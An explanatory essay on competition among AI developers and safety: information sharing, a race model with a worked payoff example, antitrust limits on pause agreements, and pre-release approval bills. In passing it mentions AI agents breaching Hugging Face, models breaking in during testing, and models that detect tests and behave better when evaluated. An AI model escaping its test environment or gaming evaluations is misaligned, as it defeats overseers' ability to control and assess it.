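Shareholders could make the new promise harder to keep. A trust set up to protect Anthropic's mission can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but NPR reports that the seven co-founders could dissolve the trust with the support of a majority of voting shareholders. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion of shares. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if a safety decision hurt profits, the share price would react and investors would have reason to pressure the company.

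### What rivals share

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 the forum announced an agreement to share information among members. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how the agreement works. Airlines also keep their pooled data secret, but the rules of their pool are public, so outsiders know who contributes and what members may do with the results.

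One use of the forum did become public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through it to detect Chinese competitors that extract outputs from their models to copy the models. This protects the members' own business, so it is weak evidence that they would share findings that mainly benefit the public.

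OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025, when they tested each other's models for safety and published what they found. Airlines never publish findings about a named competitor. However, the two AI companies tested only models already on sale. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have feared regulators' attention if they had tested unreleased ones.

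On 5 December 2026 the same two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Both are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and plan to finish moving their own systems to newer, unaffected cryptography in the first half of 2027.

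Neither company claimed to have found the weaknesses first or to be handling them more carefully than the other. This is an extreme case of shared dependence, since both companies and nearly everyone else online rely on the same cryptography. Publishing everything would also have helped attackers. It's unclear from the statement how much the two companies told each other.

Amodei showed similar restraint over the Hugging Face breach. He described OpenAI's agents in alarming terms, but wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the breach as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He wanted every developer to act as if the breach had happened to them. An airline executive might talk about a rival's crash in much the same way.

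### The case for sharing and saying less

Felstead argues that developers should share much more with each other. If one company reports an accident or a near miss, the others can avoid repeating it. Joint tests can catch problems that a company's own testers habitually overlook, and a company that learns a rival's safety method doesn't have to reinvent it. He expects developers to keep competing on their products.

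A full non-competition norm would also require AI companies to stop marketing their safety against one another. The best argument for this is that customers can't check most safety claims. A developer with a good slogan and mediocre safeguards could win business from a more careful one, which would then have less reason to spend money on safeguards. The signatories of the November statement make a related complaint about Anthropic, though they don't ask the whole industry to stay silent.

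But saying nothing about safety would also hide real differences between developers. Customers could no longer reward a developer for a measured improvement, such as an agent that exceeds its instructions less often, and recruits would find it harder to exert the pressure Amodei describes. The argument about misleading claims is therefore a stronger case for banning claims that nobody can check than for banning all safety claims. Advertising safety may also give a company a reason to hide its incidents, though Anthropic disclosed its break-ins even with a share sale only months away.

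### When being first pays most

Customers' choices and shared knowledge will do little for safety if the reward for being first is large enough. In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the rivalry among developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises an economic model of such a race by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. Companies in the model compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. The economists assume that companies see enormous value in reaching AGI first, and that an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe. A company can't spend on safety what it spends on speed.

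According to one study, as more companies join the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

If one company makes a credible commitment to move more slowly, its rivals should slow down too. A much simpler invented example shows why. Two companies each choose the share of their resources to spend on speed, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The first company's chance of winning the race is *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂), and if it wins, its system causes a catastrophe with probability *x*₁. A safe winner gains 1, and a catastrophe costs every company 1. The first company's expected payoff is then

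*x*₁(1 − *x*₁)/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁² + *x*₂²)/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

The first term is its chance of winning safely, and the second is the chance of a catastrophe, whoever wins. If every company makes the choice that is best for itself given what the others do, the results are:

| | Share spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 20% each | 20% | 0.20 each |
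| Two companies, one committed to 10% | 10% and 15% | 13% | 0.22 and 0.38 |
| Five companies | 29% each | 29% | −0.14 each |

When one company commits to spending 10% on speed, its rival becomes the favourite. Extra speed then adds less to the rival's chance of winning and justifies less extra risk, so the rival cuts its spending on speed to 15%. Both companies are better off, but the rival gains far more.

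The commitment has to be credible because the company that made it would gain by breaking it. If it secretly raised its spending on speed to 18% while its rival stayed at 15%, its expected payoff would rise from 0.22 to 0.27. A rival that suspected this would not slow down as much.

When five companies race, each expects to lose 0.14. They all keep racing because any one that dropped out would expect to lose more, 0.27. It would give up its chance of the prize and still face a 27% risk of catastrophe from the other four.

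In the economists' model, restricting computing power can backfire when there are only a few companies, because a company with more resources can devote more to safety as well as to speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. The model also implies that a government-backed project that put safety before speed could encourage private companies to be more careful.

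All this depends on how much more the winner gets than everyone else. Several developers already sell models of similar ability, so second place is evidently worth something. If that remained true of AGI, companies would have less reason to rush. But a company will race if it believes the winner takes nearly everything, even if it is wrong.

### What rivals have copied

There is some evidence for Amodei's argument. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models and committed the company to pause if the safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. Anthropic's example may have influenced them, but the British government had also asked developers to publish their safety policies before a summit that November.

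In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A few months later it argued in an essay that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to make decisions about AI. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) agrees that a single company's pause would achieve little.

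That reasoning may be correct, but it fits poorly with the idea of a race to the top. If Anthropic had expected its rivals to match its commitments to pause, it would have had good reason to keep those commitments. Still, it could be right to worry even if a rival responds. In the invented example, the rival slows down, but the committed company's chance of winning still falls from 50% to 39%. A company that thinks its rivals are more reckless than it is may not want to accept that drop.

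Anthropic has since made a different commitment, to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. In September Amodei said it would do this whether or not other developers followed. Later that month six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei says the accord calls for steps similar to Anthropic's across the industry. If so, the practice spread quickly, but with the government's help. Evaluators with this access could also make a future commitment to slow down more credible, because they would see whether the company was keeping it.

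Developers seem readier to copy a safety practice when it doesn't put them behind their competitors. A company can publish a framework or admit evaluators and still release its next model on time, but pausing would delay the release. Not every developer has adopted even the practices that cause no delay, as xAI's failing grade from the Future of Life Institute suggests.

Many people inside the companies no longer think it is enough for a company to set a good example. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. In his September plan, Amodei also called for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

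*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to that plan. But Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company has more to gain than its rivals from a slowdown that keeps everyone in the same order. Karpf wants governments to change the incentives through regulation.

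### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act is the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering the reasons for them.

Companies that share safety findings face fairly low antitrust risk. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. A 2015 law also exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together than the public debate suggests. They would still need to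 keep prices and release plans out of the exchange, because sharing those could help them limit competition.

An agreement to delay products is much riskier, because it restricts what the companies supply, and the joint research law expressly excludes such agreements. Felstead considers a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they sign a pact, a court could rule it automatically illegal. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The promises, notices and penalties that make a pause effective are also evidence of an agreement.

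Safety may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court held that competitors cannot defend themselves under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

An agreement not to advertise safety could also break antitrust law, but courts might give more weight to the reasons for it. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court refused to condemn a dental association's limits on advertising without a fuller analysis, partly because patients have trouble checking claims about dentists. By that reasoning, AI developers might be able to defend a rule against safety claims that nobody can verify, but a ban on accurate comparisons would be harder to defend.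 If each developer decided independently not to advertise safety, there would be no agreement to challenge.

The legal risk is already real. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported in September that an antitrust suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to protect themselves from competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once. Hanley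 and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Bueno de Mesquita offers a more charitable explanation, that companies may want common rules to relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up. Such a company would be acting in its own interest, and the public could still benefit. But a company that wanted a slowdown only to protect its profits would make the same request.

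Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many would welcome government guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 and later extended the public comment deadline to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026).

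### Approval before release

A law requiring developers to stop at a certain point would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced AI model, much as drug companies need approval before selling a medicine. Hashim and colleagues describe it as one of three major proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

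Amodei has proposed principles for legislation that overlap with these bills. He wants risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on speed that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Requiring approval would protect people even if customers couldn't judge safety or didn't care about it. It would also bind developers that show little interest in competing on safety. But a regulator would have to rely on the same kinds of tests as everyone else, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in actual use.

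Regulators may also be too slow. Amodei describes political institutions as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A three-month review would have taken longer than GPT-6 Astra spent as OpenAI's leading model. People who want to slow the race might welcome the delay, but an American approval rule would not stop a foreign company from releasing a comparable model abroad. Amodei opposes halting AI development partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

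Some accidents also happen during testing, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did. A rule about which models a company may sell doesn't cover how it runs its tests, but evaluators inside the company could check whether those tests were properly cut off from the internet.
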